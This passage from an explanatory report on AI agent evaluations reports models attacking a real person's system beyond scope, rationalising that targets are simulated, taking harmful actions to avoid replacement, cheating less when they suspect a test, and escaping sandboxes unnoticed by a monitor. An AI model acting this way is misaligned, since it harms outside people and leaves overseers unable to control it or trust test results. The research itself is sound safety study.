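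With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 30%). The large effect of this instruction shows that the model didn't simply ignore the summary, but the facts that justified the instruction had no effect that the researchers could see.

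One possible explanation is that the separate question made the model think about harm, which it often didn't do while working. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. If so, the failure resembles the one in Hu and colleagues' test, where models could recall facts when asked directly but often didn't apply them.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which the model's conclusions depend on what would let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments, always for the answer that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its responses, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human developers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers lacked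 the information about training needed to establish the cause.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

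Other models do respond to the relevant fact. *Deviant Machines* (2026) summarises Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 had treated being able to reach a real company's system as permission to attack it. The model attacked significantly less often when researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorized. In the same investigation, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A tester who asks for a reason should therefore also check whether the answer depends on who the model expects to read it.

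### Holding back because the attack is too hard

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often eight models would attempt a similar attack. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't go through with an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
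|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, but many of GPT-5.5's runs look like false positives. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack if the task were easier or if it were more capable. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, since the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

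The stated reasons are only a rough guide, because the models often gave a mix of reasons and may have left some out. They also don't show that a model will hold back consistently. GPT-6 Astra usually cited scope or harm when it held back, but it still attempted the attack in about a third of its runs.

### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Similar gaps occur in harmless tasks. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) tested whether four models used tools when they needed them and answered directly when they didn't. The models' choices did not match their needs in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. In most of these failures, the model recognised whether it needed a tool but acted otherwise.

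*Represented but Not Used* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents on planning tasks, where they often repeat earlier steps without making progress. It found that agents can represent which option is better without reliably using that information to decide. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that correctly predict an opponent's next move in a game but don't adapt their own play.

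Since the gap appears in arithmetic and games, an agent that states a rule and then breaks it may have the same difficulty applying rules that it has applying facts, rather than bad values. In either case, a high score on questions about rules is weak evidence that the agent will follow them.

The form of the questions matters too. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) points out that some earlier tests of values and actions relied on multiple-choice questions and prompts that mentioned the values. A prompt that mentions honesty reminds the model to be honest, so these tests may miss gaps that appear in ordinary conversations.

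### Training on the reasons for rules

If a policy can learn the right actions for the wrong reasons, developers might do better to teach the reasons as well. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of a small Llama model, which trained on different documents and then on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents explained the preferences by affordability, the other by a liking for American things. On new subjects, the first copy preferred affordable items and the second took more pro-American positions. The examples fit both explanations, and the documents determined what each copy learned from them.

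The same team tried the method on a safety test in which an agent handling a company's email learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful. Reading about the reasons for good behaviour and then training on examples of it cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. A strong alternative, training on examples that included written reasoning, cut the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough examples, that alternative did about as well as the team's method on the second model.

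The researchers also compared ways of writing rules. Some models trained only on bare rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. This happened 20% of the time in one model, compared with 12% when the rules had more detailed subrules and 2% when they came with explanations. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour overall.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found much the same with Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a temptation reduced harmful behaviour on similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers produced these examples by giving extra instructions to the model that wrote them, so the responses may have improved in other ways too.

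They also warn against training on scenarios that closely resemble the test. Such training lowered the measured rate of harmful behaviour but didn't improve results on a separate, broader set of checks, so it had in effect produced false positives. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the test and better on the broader checks.

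Developers can also train a model's explanations and actions to agree. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models to follow their own stated rules, but suggests that the improvement may not always carry over to new inputs. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model's explanations instead, and the model could then accurately explain some behaviours it had learned from other training. Agreement makes an agent easier to predict, but an agent can follow a bad rule consistently and describe it accurately.

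### Acting, asking or stopping

An agent can express its confidence by choosing whether to act, ask or stop. Let p be the chance that an action is allowed and correct. A wrong action costs H, asking someone costs A, and stopping costs S if the action would have been right. If asking always gets the correct answer, the expected costs are:

- acting: (1 − p)H
- asking: A
- stopping: pS

Acting has a lower expected loss than asking when p is above 1 − A/H, and stopping does when p is below A/S. In between, the agent should ask.

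Suppose deleting the wrong folder loses the company 500 minutes of work, asking the owner takes 5 minutes, and leaving the job undone loses 50 minutes. The agent should delete the folder only if it is more than 1 − 5/500 = 99% sure it has the right folder, and stop without asking only if it is less than 5/50 = 10% sure.

| Chance that deleting is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Cost of stopping | Best choice |
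|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 5 | 2.5 | Stop |
| 50% | 250 | 5 | 25 | Ask |
| 95% | 25 | 5 | 47.5 | Ask |
| 99.5% | 2.5 | 5 | 49.75 | Act |

If nobody is available to ask, the agent should act only when (1 − p)H is less than pS, which means p must be above H/(H + S), or 91%. This is the threshold from the penalty rule for exams, with H/S as the penalty. Asking is also not worthwhile if it takes more than about 45 minutes, because for any p, either acting or stopping then has a lower expected loss.

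If the agent follows the 99% threshold, at least 99% of the deletions it makes without asking should be right, but checking this takes a lot of data. If 100 such deletions contain no mistakes, the 95% interval for the error rate still extends to 3.7%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 380 deletions with no mistakes.

The calculation is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of p. An agent that has convinced itself that its target is simulated will pass almost any threshold. Requiring permission regardless of the agent's confidence is safer when a mistake could seriously hurt someone outside the task.

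### Models that suspect a test

All these tests assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this *evaluation invariance*, and calls a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's audit connected such awareness to a specific choice or action in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't measure how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

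A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

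Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of the test runs, the measured cheating rate will be 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%. In real use, where it would seldom have reason to suspect a test, the rate could be over three times as high.

A model that suspects it is in an alignment test may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it sees no harm in an attack. In tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, the newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but suspected an alignment test far more often, so the researchers couldn't confidently attribute the difference to better training. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently with real ones.

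UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Details appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In one experiment, researchers asked models to try to get out of a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so it succeeded unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The experiment measures what the model can do when asked, which may be very different from what it would choose to do.

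Reading a model's reasoning as well should help, but models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way. It also reports that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

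A tester can treat the signs of a test as another fact that shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour, and compare runs with and without them. Although obvious signs are easy to add, it may be impossible to remove every subtle one. If the agent suspects a test in both versions, it will behave the same way in both, and it will wrongly appear that suspecting a test doesn't affect its behaviour.
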